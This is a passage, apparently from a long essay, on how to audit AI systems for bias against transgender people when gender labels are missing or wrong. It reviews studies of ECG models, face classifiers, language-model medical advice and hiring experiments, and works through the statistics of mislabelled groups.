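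Complaints show that a failure happened but not how common it is. If 30 transgender users report a fault, an auditor still needs to know how many transgender people used the system and how often it failed for everyone else. People also have to notice a failure before they can report it, which is easier for a passenger stopped by a body scanner than for a job applicant rejected by software they never see.

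Auditors can also work with the people a system affects. Transgender volunteers could test a product on their own photographs or résumés, decide together which results count as harmful, and publish their findings without handing over personal data. Andrus and Villeneuve point to Indigenous tribes that collected their own data and rejected "blood quantum", an outside standard that defines membership by ancestry.

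This kind of involvement has been tried more in design than in auditing. For *How Transgender People and Communities Were Involved in Trans Technology Design Processes*, Haimson, Nham and colleagues interviewed 115 people who had created technology to help transgender people. Those creators presumably wanted the community's help, whereas the vendor of a hiring tool may not let outsiders test it. Volunteers are also unlikely to be typical of all transgender users, so their tests are better for finding faults than for measuring how often they occur.

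A third option is to let users correct the system. Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025), in *Fairness Through Feedback*, propose the following procedure for software that guesses gender from a face:

1. The software shows the user its guess.
2. The user has five seconds to enter "man", "woman" or "non-binary" if the guess is wrong.
3. The software accepts a valid correction as final.
4. If the user enters nothing, the software treats its own guess as confirmed.

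Quaresmini and Zanotti have built only a preliminary prototype. They trained it on faces labelled male or female, so it never outputs "non-binary" and a non-binary user has to correct it every time. They would forbid using such software to decide who gets a service or benefit. One of their examples is Giggle, an Australian women-only app. Its software accepted Roxanne Tickle, a transgender woman, but a person later reviewed her picture, classed her as a man and blocked her account.

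Quaresmini and Zanotti themselves raise the objection that the company could simply ask users their gender. In most cases it should, because asking costs less than a face analyser and doesn't involve telling some users that they look like the wrong gender. Their proposal makes more sense as a way to limit the damage where companies will use the technology anyway.

Corrections could also give an auditor some evidence, but they would understate the error rate. If the software were wrong about 40 of 1,000 users and only 15 corrected it within five seconds, the error rate calculated from corrections would be 1.5% instead of 4%. A log of corrections would also be sensitive, because many people who changed "man" to "woman" would be transgender. Quaresmini and Zanotti would therefore reuse photographs and corrections only if the user opted in.

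### Searching for clusters of errors

An auditor can also search for groups of similar people for whom a model works badly. In *Auditing Algorithmic Fairness in Machine Learning for Health with Severity-based LOGAN*, Ovalle, Dev and colleagues (2022) did this with a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die in hospital. Their data came from MIMIC-III, a large database of anonymised patient records.

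The method builds on k-means, a standard technique that sorts people into clusters with similar records. LOGAN, an earlier tool, adds a preference for clusters in which the model is more accurate for one labelled group than for another. The severity-based version, called SLOGAN, also tries to ensure that the two groups in each cluster are about equally ill. Otherwise a gap might only mean that one group had sicker patients, whose outcomes could be harder to predict. SLOGAN looks for the clusters that make this sum as small as possible:

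L_c + λL_b + γL_s

- L_c measures how different the patients within each cluster are from one another.
- L_b is the gap in accuracy between groups A and B. Its weight, λ, is zero or negative, so a larger gap makes the sum smaller.
- L_s measures the difference in illness. For each cluster, it takes group A's total score on SOFA, a scale of organ failure, subtracts group B's total and squares the result. Its weight, γ, is zero or positive.

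In one test, the model's accuracy was 75.0% for patients with diabetes and 84.1% for those without, a gap of 9.1 points. In the worst cluster that SLOGAN found, the figures were 54.5% and 91.7%, a gap of 37 points. That cluster had an unusually large share of patients with other chronic illnesses.

SLOGAN can therefore find a problem that does not show up in an overall average, but it still needs labels. Both L_b and L_s compare group A with group B, so someone has to assign patients to those groups first. An auditor with no label for transgender patients could not use SLOGAN to compare them with other patients.

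Ovalle and colleagues also tested groups they called "assigned male at birth" and "assigned female at birth". They do not say which database field these came from, and elsewhere they call the attribute "sex" or "gender". The field was probably ordinary recorded sex. If so, the study does not establish that the entries record sex assigned at birth, as the labels imply.

The results for these groups are also fragile. Every patient belongs to one group or the other, so a search for gaps between them should give the same result whichever group is compared with the other. Ovalle and colleagues searched once for each group and chose the weights that exposed the largest gaps, so the two searches used different weights. In the "assigned male at birth" search, the clusters they flagged as biased contained 13% of the 309 patients in the test data. In the "assigned female at birth" search, the flagged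 clusters contained only 4%, or about a dozen people.

An auditor could drop the two groups and look for clusters with many errors. The invented system described earlier is wrong about half of its 80 transgender patients. If hormone prescriptions placed most of them in one cluster, that cluster's error rate would stand out. But to explain it, someone would have to read the records and work out that the patients were transgender, which is the exposure the auditor wanted to avoid. If their records looked like everyone else's, the errors would be spread over many clusters and the search would probably miss them. Ovalle and colleagues warn that a search that flags nothing does not show that a model is safe.

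### What happens when nobody counts

The most serious problem for people who oppose labels is that a disparity nobody can count is easy to deny. A company can dismiss each complaint as an isolated mistake. Early in the pandemic, many US states and localities left race out of their Covid-19 data. Andrus and Villeneuve report that this largely obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were until the data improved. Some companies may prefer not to know, because evidence of discrimination can create legal liability if they have no plan to fix it.

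Opponents of labelling can also have unwelcome allies. Guyan (2025), in *Rainbow trap*, questions whether inclusion in datasets is always good for LGBTQ people, and stresses that this criticism comes from the left. For very different reasons, President Trump's order told federal agencies to stop requesting gender identity. In either case, an auditor who later needs the data will not have it.

The most promising reply is to collect the labels voluntarily and keep them from the company under audit. Applicants could give their gender identity to an independent organisation, which would receive the company's decisions under code numbers, match the two and return only the totals. In a data trust, an independent trustee looks after the information. In a data cooperative, the members pool and govern it themselves, so they can also decide which categories to use and what counts as unfair. Secure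 multiparty computation, a form of encryption, lets the organisations calculate the totals without anyone seeing an individual's label. Andrus and Villeneuve noted in 2022 that Meta and Airbnb had begun to explore arrangements with third parties.

A separate holder could also make estimates for small groups more precise. If ten of the 19 or so transgender applicants to an average pymetrics position volunteered their gender identity, and the system advanced half of those ten, the margin of error would be about 31 percentage points. By pooling 40 such positions, the holder could reduce it to about 5 points without any employer learning who was transgender. The result would still describe only volunteers, and people with the most to fear from disclosure would be the least likely to volunteer.

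Storing the data with an independent holder would still leave some risk. Privacy methods that blur the data can produce misleading results, especially for a group as small as ten people. A court might order the holder to hand over any records it can read, so the holder should delete them once the audit is over. Andrus and Villeneuve add that data from volunteers can help others identify people who never took part. They also doubt that companies will work with trusts or cooperatives unless forced to. They want regulators to enforce both privacy and discrimination rules strictly enough that using an independent holder becomes the easiest way for a company to get sensitive data.

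## What tests of AI systems have found

The five positions differ partly over values but also depend on three questions of fact: what AI systems respond to, how far a wrong label distorts an audit's result, and whether auditors can get better labels. Experiments bear most directly on the first. Sullivan's default would suit every audit if every system responded to birth sex, but auditors would have little use for birth sex if systems responded only to names and faces. In the tests so far, what a system responds to depends on whether it analyzes a body, a face or text.

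### Hearts, body fat and bones

The most thorough test of a system that uses measurements of the body comes from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Its researchers had already trained a model to distinguish male from female patients using electrocardiograms (ECGs), ten-second recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They developed it with recordings from 774,783 patients, and it classified 90.4% of the test patients correctly, using patterns that doctors cannot see. The model scores each ECG from 0 (typically female) to 1 (typically male).

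Adel, Sang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence evaluation of electrocardiographic characteristics and interval changes in transgender patients*, ran this model on the ECGs of transgender patients who had hormone treatment. The table gives the mean "male pattern" score, with the number of patients in brackets:

| Patients | Before hormones | After starting hormones |
| --- | --- | --- |
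| Trans women, all available ECGs | 0.84 (86) | 0.59 (173) |
| Trans women with an ECG from both periods | 0.88 (46) | 0.59 (46) |
| Trans men, all available ECGs | 0.16 (47) | 0.41 (53) |
| Trans men with an ECG from both periods | 0.24 (18) | 0.45 (18) |

The patients' scores changed substantially after they started hormone treatment, although their birth sex and, presumably, their gender identity did not. Neither label alone can therefore explain the result. Birth sex matches the scores before treatment well. Hormones then moved each group's scores towards the other end of the scale, though the trans women's average stayed above the trans men's. Adel and colleagues suggest that the model detects a combination of chromosomes and hormones. An auditor would need to know both sex assigned at birth and hormone treatment to predict a patient's score.

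Even then the prediction would be rough. The standard deviation among trans women rose from 0.25 before treatment to 0.36 after, so the model probably still placed some of them near the male end and others near the female end.

Individual ECG measurements in trans women did not all move towards the usual female value either. The QTc interval, roughly the time the heart's lower chambers take to contract and recover, is longer in cisgender women than in cisgender men. In trans women it lengthened from about 420 to 435 milliseconds, towards the usual female value. The PR interval, the time a signal takes to travel from the upper chambers to the lower ones, is shorter in cisgender women, but in trans women it lengthened from 146 to 156 milliseconds, away from the usual female value. Age may explain part of this. Naeem (2026) notes in *Demographic-aware temporal graph attention for fair and accurate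 cardiac abnormality detection* that conduction through the heart slows as people get older, and anyone with two ECGs was older at the second.

The study has other limits. Doctors had ordered the ECGs for medical reasons that the researchers did not collect. The sample included patients with heart disease but excluded non-binary patients. In the larger comparison, the "before" and "after" groups were only partly the same people. This difference between the groups probably does not explain the fall, because the average for the 46 trans women with ECGs from both periods fell by 0.29, slightly more than in the full sample.

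A more serious limit for auditors is that the model predicts sex, while an audit of a medical tool should measure how often the tool misses disease. Researchers have adapted the same algorithm to detect atrial fibrillation and cardiac amyloidosis, in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart. If those versions rely on features that hormones change, their error rates may be different for transgender patients taking hormones, but the scores above don't measure this.

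Other tools take sex as an input, so their output depends on what is entered as well as on the patient's body. Adel and colleagues mention a group of trans women for whom a standard calculator of ten-year heart risk gave significantly different estimates depending on whether researchers entered "male" or "female". Naeem built an ECG model that uses "biological sex", coded 0 or 1, to adjust how it processes the trace, aiming to make diagnosis equally good for men and women. The Mayo evidence suggests that neither code fits a trans woman who takes oestrogen. If the entry is missing, the model substitutes an average of 0.475. Naeem describes this as the proportion of female patients in the training data, but elsewhere gives 47.5% as the proportion of males in the full dataset.

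Bathroom scales that estimate body fat have the same difficulty. They pass a weak current through the body, measure how strongly the body impedes it, and put the result into an equation with the user's height, weight, age and, usually, sex. *This Whole Thing Smacks of Gender* (Albert and Delano, 2021) criticized these devices. If the equation includes sex, changing that setting changes the reading for the same body. Hormone treatment changes a person's fat and muscle, so there may be no setting that gives a trans user a correct reading. An auditor could check this only by comparing the readings with a more accurate measurement of body fat, and would again need to know who had taken hormones.

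An earlier test, which used bone images, gave results closer to birth sex. In *Beyond Human Perception*, Yune, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained a model to predict sex from X-rays of the left hand. It was right for 95.9% of 1,531 test images, while two radiologists who tried 50 images scored 58% and 46%, about as well as guessing. The researchers also tested the model on 44 patients who were transgender or had conditions that affect sexual development. Its prediction matched the sex assigned at birth for nine of the 11 transgender patients (seven of eight trans men and two of three trans women).

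Sex differences in the skeleton arise mostly during puberty, so treatment that starts in adulthood may leave them in place. But with only 11 people, the true rate of agreement could be anything from about half to nearly all. Yune and colleagues also chose to treat sex assigned at birth as the correct answer for these patients. If they had used gender identity, the same 11 outputs would have included nine errors instead of two.

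### Faces

The best-known audit of face analysis is *Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested commercial products that classify people by gender, using photographs of members of parliament from Africa and Europe. They labelled each politician as female or male based on name, title and appearance, and labelled skin type separately. According to Naeem, the products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

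Two gender labels were enough to find that gap, but comparing only women with men would have understated it because errors were worst for women with darker skin. Auditors could not use those labels to tell how the products treated transgender people, who would have been counted only as women or men.

For *How Computers See Gender* (2019), Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, Jacob Paul and Jed Brubaker tested four commercial gender classification services on Instagram photographs whose hashtags gave a gender, such as #woman, #transman or #nonbinary. The services correctly classified roughly 98% of the women and men, 87% of the trans women and 71% of the trans men. They misclassified every non-binary person because they could only output "male" or "female".

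If the audit had used only #woman and #man, it would have missed this error and the services would have looked almost perfect. The hashtags also bias the sample, because people who post under #transman have chosen to be visible and may not look like trans men in general. Both audits tested products from the 2010s, so the percentages are weak evidence about software on sale today, but the choice of labels can still determine whether an audit detects an error.

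The lower score for trans men also suggests that the services responded to something in people's appearance that did not always match their gender identity. If the services had detected birth sex, they would have misclassified nearly all the trans women and trans men, but they classified most of them correctly. Gender presentation fits these results better than gender identity or birth sex.

### Text that mentions transgender people

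A language model's input is only text unless someone sends it an image. This makes it the easiest kind of system to test with a counterfactual audit, which changes only the words that indicate gender. The auditor supplies the gender labels, so none are missing. The auditor can also write as many cases with transgender patients as the budget allows, so transgender people's small share of the population doesn't limit the sample.

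Testing AI systems for bias can cost very little. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) paid $14.68 for more than 37,000 responses.

Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, tested seven models in English and Spanish: two versions each of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, and Llama 3 70B. In the first experiment they gave a model ten words, five positive and five negative, and told it to pair each with "cisgender" or "transgender". They repeated this 50 times for each of eight categories, such as appearance, risk and veracity, and calculated a score:

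Bias = N_t / (P_t + N_t) + P_c / (P_c + N_c) − 1

N and P are the numbers of negative and positive words, and t and c stand for the label the model chose. Suppose a model pairs four negative and two positive words with "transgender", and one negative and three positive words with "cisgender". The score is 4/6 + 3/4 − 1, or about 0.42. Zero means no association, and 1 means the model paired every negative word with "transgender" and every positive word with "cisgender".

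The models expressed no preference when the researchers asked them directly, but their scores on the word task were positive in most categories and in both languages. Hirsch and colleagues warn that the task ignores context. A newspaper article that defends transgender people against a charge of deceit still puts "transgender" and "deceit" side by side, and a model trained on it could learn to associate the two words without learning to accuse transgender people of deceit.

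In the second experiment, which was closer to a real decision, a model acting as a medical scheduler had to give one appointment to either a cisgender or a transgender patient. The researchers gave it each patient's name, age, sex assigned at birth and gender identity. They used 100 pairs of patients for each type of appointment and presented every pair in both orders.

The GPT and Gemini models gave transgender patients significantly more of the appointments for HIV tests, other sexual health tests and mental health care. Most models favoured cisgender patients for gynaecology and breast care, and nearly all did for prostate examinations. Giving both patients equally urgent symptoms reduced the differences but did not remove them. Making a model explain its choice narrowed the gaps in gynaecology and prostate care, but not in sexual and mental health.

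Hirsch and colleagues see stereotypes in these choices, and in some cases they are clearly right. Llama rejected a transgender patient for a transvaginal ultrasound on the assumption that gender-affirming care had made the scan unnecessary, but many trans men still have a uterus and ovaries. Other choices are harder to judge. Choosing a cisgender woman over a trans woman for that ultrasound could be correct. For HIV tests, a model with no clinical information might favour the transgender patient because transgender people have higher rates of infection on average. Hirsch and colleagues object to letting such averages decide between individuals. That is a reasonable view about fairness, but a scheduler that used the averages would be relying on a real difference between groups.

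An audit that reported results for transgender people separately by birth sex could distinguish a gynaecology clinic that passes over trans men from one that passes over trans women. These are different faults, and a single "transgender" group combines them.

Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*, gave four models 38 prompts, in pairs with and without a mention of an LGBTQIA+ identity. They had medically trained reviewers read the answers instead of counting choices. The reviewers judged roughly half inappropriate, often because of factual errors. The rate was similar with and without the mention, so comparing rates alone would have found no disparity. Reading the answers is slower, but it can reveal differences in the kind of mistake.

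### Replacing "man" with "woman"

Most audits of medical language models compare men with women and do not mention transgender people. The latest large one found very little difference between men and women. Young and Matthews tested 17 models in early November 2026, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The models rated patients' pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid. Only the patient's race and sex varied within each case, indicated either by words such as "Black woman" or by a name.

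None of the study's 1,386 comparisons with a White man was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. On the 50 cases written by a clinician, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points. Ratings for women were not consistently higher or lower than those for men. Human doctors have done worse. In one emergency department study that Young and Matthews cite, 45% of women and 56% of men with similar pain received an opioid.

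The opioid results are less reassuring than the pain ratings. Most comparisons on the clinician-written cases ruled out a difference of more than 5 percentage points in how often the model offered an opioid. A few could not rule out a 16-point difference, which is larger than the 11-point gap in that emergency department.

Young and Matthews also measured the "noise floor", which is how often a model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same. Many audits leave this out. One of their models, Ministral 3, chose differently about strong opioids in 16.0% of pairs when they reran the same prompt with a different random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices. When they changed both the seed and the patient's identity, it chose differently in 18.9%. An auditor with only the second figure might report that identity changes almost one decision in five, although identity could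 account for about 3 percentage points of that figure.

This matters for Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, who found much larger effects. They wrote 50 cases in which the patient's sex should make no difference to the initial diagnosis. First they removed the patient's sex and made four models guess it, then they allowed the models to decline. Finally they stated the sex and asked for the five likeliest diagnoses. These are the results at a middle setting for randomness:

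| Model | Guessed female | Declined to guess when allowed | Diagnoses differed between male and female versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) | 70% | 100% | 78% |
| DeepSeek | 61% | 58% | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59% | 84% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 80% | 58% |

The guesses varied by medical specialty. Every model labelled all the psychiatry and rheumatology patients female and all the urology patients male. In the results, all the cardiology patients were also labelled male, although the paper's discussion lists cardiology among the specialties that models often labelled female.

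Only the last column measures something that could affect a patient, and it is hard to interpret. A pair counted as different if at least one diagnosis appeared in only one list. Tsintsiper and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of shared diagnoses by the number of distinct diagnoses across both lists. Two lists of five that share four diagnoses score 4/6, or 0.67. The models averaged between 0.66 and 0.78, so the lists typically differed by about one diagnosis. The overlap also shrank when the researchers increased the randomness setting, which suggests that some of the difference was noise. They describe no comparison of two sets of answers about the same patient with the same stated sex, which would be needed to tell how much of the difference was noise.

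Tsintsiper and colleagues define sex as "sex assigned at birth", but the models in their study received only the words "male" and "female" or matching pronouns, so the test measures a response to those words. Young and Matthews also write of "sex" but used "man", "woman", names and pronouns. The difference in wording hardly matters for an ordinary chatbot, which receives only the words. It would matter to a reader who took either study as evidence about trans women, because a doctor might describe the same trans woman as "a 40-year-old woman" or "a 40-year-old transgender woman", and neither study tested the second description.

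In *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare*, Liu, Ke and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a gender label that described no real person. They told six models to play a female doctor, a male doctor and a doctor of unstated gender, without changing the patient. The models answered 117 picture-quiz cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in each role.

Liu and colleagues counted the diagnosis as the same under all three instructions in 91% to 97% of cases, although they treated three wrong answers as the same even if they differed. The models were less consistent when asked whether the patient's gender was relevant to the diagnosis. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in more than 90% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 81% and Llama 3.1 8B in 59%. Llama called the patient's gender relevant more often when it played a male doctor. The doctor existed only in the instructions, so only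 their wording could have caused the difference.

### How far rewritten prompts resemble real use

People rarely state their gender when they ask a question about weight loss, so a model is more likely to infer it from a name, an earlier conversation or a passing remark. A counterfactual audit that relies on one cue may therefore not predict how the model responds to another. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-5.2 and two smaller open models, using 14.8 million prompts that asked for medical, salary or legal advice.

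They signalled race and gender in several ways: a first name, an explicit description, or an earlier conversation by a user from the group. For race they also used dialect. For each prompt they measured how far a cue moved the answer from the answer without any cue, and then correlated these shifts across prompts. A correlation of 1 would mean that two cues moved the answers in the same pattern. The detailed results are for race:

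| Comparison | Average correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Same race, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same race, names and explicit descriptions | 0.84 |
| Same race, earlier conversations and other cues | 0.70 |
| Same race, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Black and White users, same type of cue | 0.98 |

The type of cue mattered more than the group it pointed to. This may be partly because every prompt with a name included the same kind of note about the user, and a model could respond to the note whatever the name. But the choice of cue also changed the findings about bias. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, some cues led to more favourable answers for Black users and others for White users. Tonneau and colleagues report similar patterns for gender.

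In the pain study, Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate patients of every other identity slightly higher than White men when the prompt gave only names. Almost all of the difference came from one of the two White men, Greg Baker. The other patients scored 0.13 points higher on average than Greg Baker, but only 0.01 points higher than the second White man, Todd Walsh. An audit that used only Greg Baker to represent White men could have mistaken the effect of one name for a demographic bias, an error that testing a second name would have revealed.

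The form of the question also affects the result. Young and Matthews cite an audit by Vohra and Ravikiran in which the choice between rating and ranking applicants affected the results as much as demographics did. This may help explain why Hirsch and colleagues found strong preferences while the pain study found almost none. If a model's ratings of two patients differed by a hundredth of a point, always in the same direction, a rating test would show nothing worth reporting, but a test that forced the model to pick one patient would show the same preference every time. Forced choice is the right test when a clinic has only one appointment available, though it is a poor guide to how a tool will assess patients one by one.

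The two studies also differ in their groups, models and tasks, so they do not show that language models are biased against transgender people but not against women. Nobody has yet made both comparisons with the same test on current models.

Auditors can learn more from a counterfactual test if they compare the model with people. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote medical cases by swapping the patient's gender, removing it or changing the tone. They had doctors and five language models decide whether the patient needed care, and no doctor saw two versions of the same case. On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the doctors' majority view 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual doctors did.

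Gourabathina and colleagues then looked only at cases where the doctors' majority view stayed the same, in case some rewrites had changed the medical facts. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points after the rewrites and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2, while the doctors' rose by 0.8. This comparison favors the doctors, because choosing cases where their majority view did not change nearly guarantees that their scores stay steady. The averages also combine changes to gender and tone, and for two of the models, the tone changes did more damage. If women and men describe their symptoms in different tones, a model's sensitivity to tone could disadvantage one group, just as a résumé screener that penalizes career breaks could.

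Counterfactual audits have two other limits that better wording cannot fix. They do not show how many real users encounter the tested wording, so they cannot replace a comparison of actual decisions. They are also of little use for systems that analyze bodily measurements such as ECGs, because nobody can edit a patient's ECG to show what it would look like if the patient were another sex. Comparing the Mayo patients' ECGs from before and after hormone treatment is about as close as researchers can get.

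### Employers and voters

Tests of people have gone further than tests of AI in separating the effect of how someone looks from the effect of what others know about them. Taryn Eames, an economist at the University of Toronto, sent 10,022 invented job applications to employers in Germany in 2025. German applicants usually enclose a photograph and reference letters from past employers, and it is hard to get an old letter reissued in a new name. Eames could therefore vary whether an application included an old letter in a man's name and whether the face in the photograph was edited to look more masculine.

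According to the experiment's official registration, *Visibility as Vulnerability* (Eames, 2025), each of 5,011 employers received two applications, one from a seemingly cisgender woman and one with at least one of the signals. Some of the women in the comparison group had also changed their names, from one woman's name to another, so that a name change alone would not identify the other group.

Dolan (2026), in *Hiring bias against transgender women depends on both identity and appearance*, reports that each signal alone cut positive responses by about 10%, and the two together by 32%. The Data Driven Trans Doc (2026), in *We Have Evidence that Passability is the Gateway to Economic Freedom*, gives the response rates for three of the four groups. The fourth follows from Dolan's figure:

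| Application | Number sent | Positive responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither signal | 5,011 | 47.6% |
| Masculine face only | 1,689 | 43.0% |
| Former male name only | 1,594 | 43.5% |
| Both | 1,728 | about 32% |

Applicants with both signals had a much lower response rate than the roughly 39% expected if the two penalties had compounded. One explanation is that each signal is ambiguous alone, but the two together leave little doubt. Some cisgender women have masculine features, and an employer may overlook an old letter.

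Accounts of the results do not fully agree. Assigned Media's *Journal Club* (2026) reports a penalty of 13% for applicants with only the former name and 28% for those with both signals, apparently counting interview offers. Its overall figure for the trans applicants, 17.1%, matches the average of the penalties in the table. It also reports that discrimination almost disappeared where employers were short of workers.

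The applicants in this experiment were fictitious, so employers could respond only to a photograph and a name on a letter, not to anyone's actual birth sex or gender identity. Suppose an audit instead identifies trans women through a confidential survey, and half of those who apply to a firm are not recognizable as transgender from either a photograph or a name. If the firm treats that half like any other women and the rest face the average penalty of 17%, the audit will find a gap of only about 8.5%. That figure would be correct for trans women as a group, but it would understate the penalty for applicants the firm recognizes as transgender.

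The American experiment *How Does the Intersection of Sex and Nonbinary Gender Identity Affect Hiring* (Eames, 2025) used first names to indicate sex and "they/them" pronouns to indicate a non-binary identity. Non-binary applicants with male and female names faced similar levels of discrimination for being non-binary. But employers in male-dominated occupations also penalized the female-named applicants, and those in female-dominated occupations penalized the male-named ones. Combining all non-binary applicants into one group would have hidden these opposite effects.

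Baum (2026), in *Evaluating Transgender Candidates*, asked American voters to rate fictional candidates for Congress, varying transgender identity separately from visible gender presentation. Voters rated transgender candidates lower than otherwise identical cisgender ones, and appearance affected ratings independently of transgender identity.

An auditor could use the German design almost unchanged to test a hiring system that accepts photographs and attachments. Sending all four versions of each application would show whether the system reacts to the face, the old name or only the two together. The auditor would not need to ask real applicants about their gender.

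## How far a wrong or missing label changes the result

Auditors who study real decisions rely on existing records, in which some labels are wrong and many are blank. Those who invent applicants as test cases can avoid this problem, because they assign the labels themselves. A few wrong labels barely change a comparison between two large groups, but they can badly distort one that involves a small group.

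### When the errors are random

Suppose an auditor compares a system's error rates for two groups, A and B, using imperfect labels. The result depends on four quantities:

- r_A is the true error rate for people who belong to A, and r_B is the true rate for people who belong to B.
- p is the share of people labelled A who do belong to A.
- q is the share of people labelled B who do belong to B.

Everyone belongs to one group or the other. The people labelled A are therefore a mixture of real As and mislabelled Bs, and the same is true in reverse for the people labelled B:

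- Observed rate for label A = p × r_A + (1 − p) × r_B
- Observed rate for label B = q × r_B + (1 − q) × r_A

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

Observed gap = (p + q − 1) × (r_A − r_B)

The observed gap is the true gap multiplied by p + q − 1. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) proves an equivalent result and uses it to train fairer models on unreliable labels. The paper points out that if p + q equals 1, the labels contain no information about the groups, so the observed gap is zero whatever the true gap.

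If the system is wrong about 20% of women and 10% of men, and 99% of the labels in each group are correct, the auditor will observe error rates of 19.9% and 10.1%, a gap of 9.8 points instead of 10.

The same error rate distorts results much more for rare groups. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients are transgender, and a label is right for 99% of transgender patients and 99% of everyone else. It correctly marks 99 transgender patients as transgender, but it also marks 99 of the other 9,900. Only half the people labelled transgender are transgender, so the observed gap between the groups is about half the true one.

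*When algorithms infer gender* (Gronsbell, Thurston and colleagues, 2025) lists one algorithm whose "transgender" label was right 48% of the time, while its other label was almost always right. At those rates, a true 20-point gap between the two groups would appear as about 9.6 points.

The sociologist Michael Biggs made this kind of objection to the 2021 census of England and Wales, which counted 262,112 adults as having a gender identity different from their sex registered at birth. The Office for Statistics Regulation cancelled the accreditation of these figures at the census office's request (*OSR publishes its final report on the review of the statistics*).

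An auditor who knows p and q can reverse the shrinkage by dividing the observed gap by p + q − 1. In the last example, dividing 9.6 by 0.48 recovers the original gap of 20. But the same division roughly doubles the margin of error.

All of this assumes that the system treats mislabelled members of a group the same as the rest of that group. Epidemiologists call labelling errors of this kind non-differential. They usually make a difference between groups look smaller, as EFSA's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* explains, and they make a real difference harder to detect. *Effects of Non-Differential Exposure Misclassification on False Conclusions in Hypothesis-Generating Studies* notes that in simple cases they should not produce more false alarms.

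*Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* describes an exception that arises when there are more than two categories. Suppose a system makes errors on 10% of women, 10% of men and 30% of non-binary people. If non-binary people make up 5% of those labelled women and none of those labelled men, the observed error rates are 11% for women and 10% for men, so the audit shows a gap between women and men that does not exist.

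### When the errors are related to the outcome

Label errors can do more damage if the system treats mislabelled people differently. Take 100 women and 100 men. The system is wrong about 30 of the women and 20 of the men, a gap of 10 points. The records list ten of the women as men. The table shows how the observed gap depends on which ten they are:

| Ten women listed as men | Error rate, labelled women | Error rate, labelled men | Observed gap |
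| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System wrong about 3 of them | 27/90 = 30.0% | 23/110 = 20.9% | 9.1 points |
| System wrong about 6 of them | 24/90 = 26.7% | 26/110 = 23.6% | 3.0 points |
| System wrong about none of them | 30/90 = 33.3% | 20/110 = 18.2% | 15.2 points |
| System wrong about all of them | 20/90 = 22.2% | 30/110 = 27.3% | −5.1 points |

In the first row, the errors are unrelated to the outcome, and the formula applies. In the other rows, the gap shrinks, grows or reverses, even though ten women are mislabeled each time.

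The pattern in the last row is plausible in medicine, where a wrong entry in the sex field can itself cause a tool to make an error. The auditor then counts that error against the wrong group.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows how much guessing race from neighbourhood can distort an audit of a lender. In its invented example, the lender approves everyone in a rich area and no one in a poor one. The richer racial group makes up 70% of the rich area and 30% of the poor one, so the true gap in approval rates is 40 points. An auditor who assigns everyone to the majority group of their neighbourhood finds a gap of 100 points.

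In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) found that using an algorithm to guess race from names and addresses exaggerated a racial gap in car insurance premiums. They used data on 1.85 million North Carolina voters and matched each voter to an average premium. Based on the race voters reported, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than White voters. The gap rose to $3.42 with the guessed labels, whereas randomly mislabeling voters would have reduced it to $1.71.

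The gap rose because the algorithm's mistakes depended on where people lived, and so did the premiums. The study's design made this link very likely, because Xin and colleagues assigned each voter the average premium for their postal area, age and gender. Gender labels may depend less on location. Still, the result shows that an auditor can't assume a poor label only makes a disparity look smaller.

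### Women and men

The number of wrong labels limits how far they can change the measured gap between women and men. Suppose a system has true error rates of 20% for 10,000 women and 10% for 10,000 men, and the records label 100 of the women as men and 100 of the men as women. The measured gap shrinks most if the system was wrong about all 100 mislabeled women and right about all 100 mislabeled men, which gives observed rates of 19% and 11%. It grows most in the opposite case, which gives 21% and 9%. The true gap of 10 points therefore appears as a gap of between 8 and 12 points.

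Switching from gender identity to sex assigned at birth would change the label for few people in most adult populations, since only about 0.8% of US adults are transgender. The choice will rarely change a large finding about women and men. It could change a small one, because a true gap of 1 point might appear as anything from −1 to 3 points. The choice also matters more in a young population.

A comparison of women and men can be nearly accurate and still hide a high error rate for transgender people. Suppose 1% of the women in an audit are transgender, and the system is wrong about 30% of them and 10% of the other women. Among 10,000 women, it makes 30 errors for the 100 transgender women and 990 for the rest. The overall error rate is 10.2%, which is 0.2 points above the rate for the other women and within the margin of error of about 0.6 points for a sample of that size.

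If men's error rate were 10%, an auditor would need more than 350,000 people of each sex to detect the 0.2-point difference reliably, and would still not know its cause. With a second label, the failure is easy to see in the original 10,000 women, because the auditor would find 30 errors among the 100 transgender women instead of the expected ten or so.

### How many people an audit needs

Auditors can calculate in advance how large a group must be. Suppose a system's error rate for most patients is known to be 10%, and the auditor wants to find out whether it is 20% for transgender patients. Write e₀ for the known rate and e₁ for the rate the auditor wants to be able to detect. The number of people needed in the group is:

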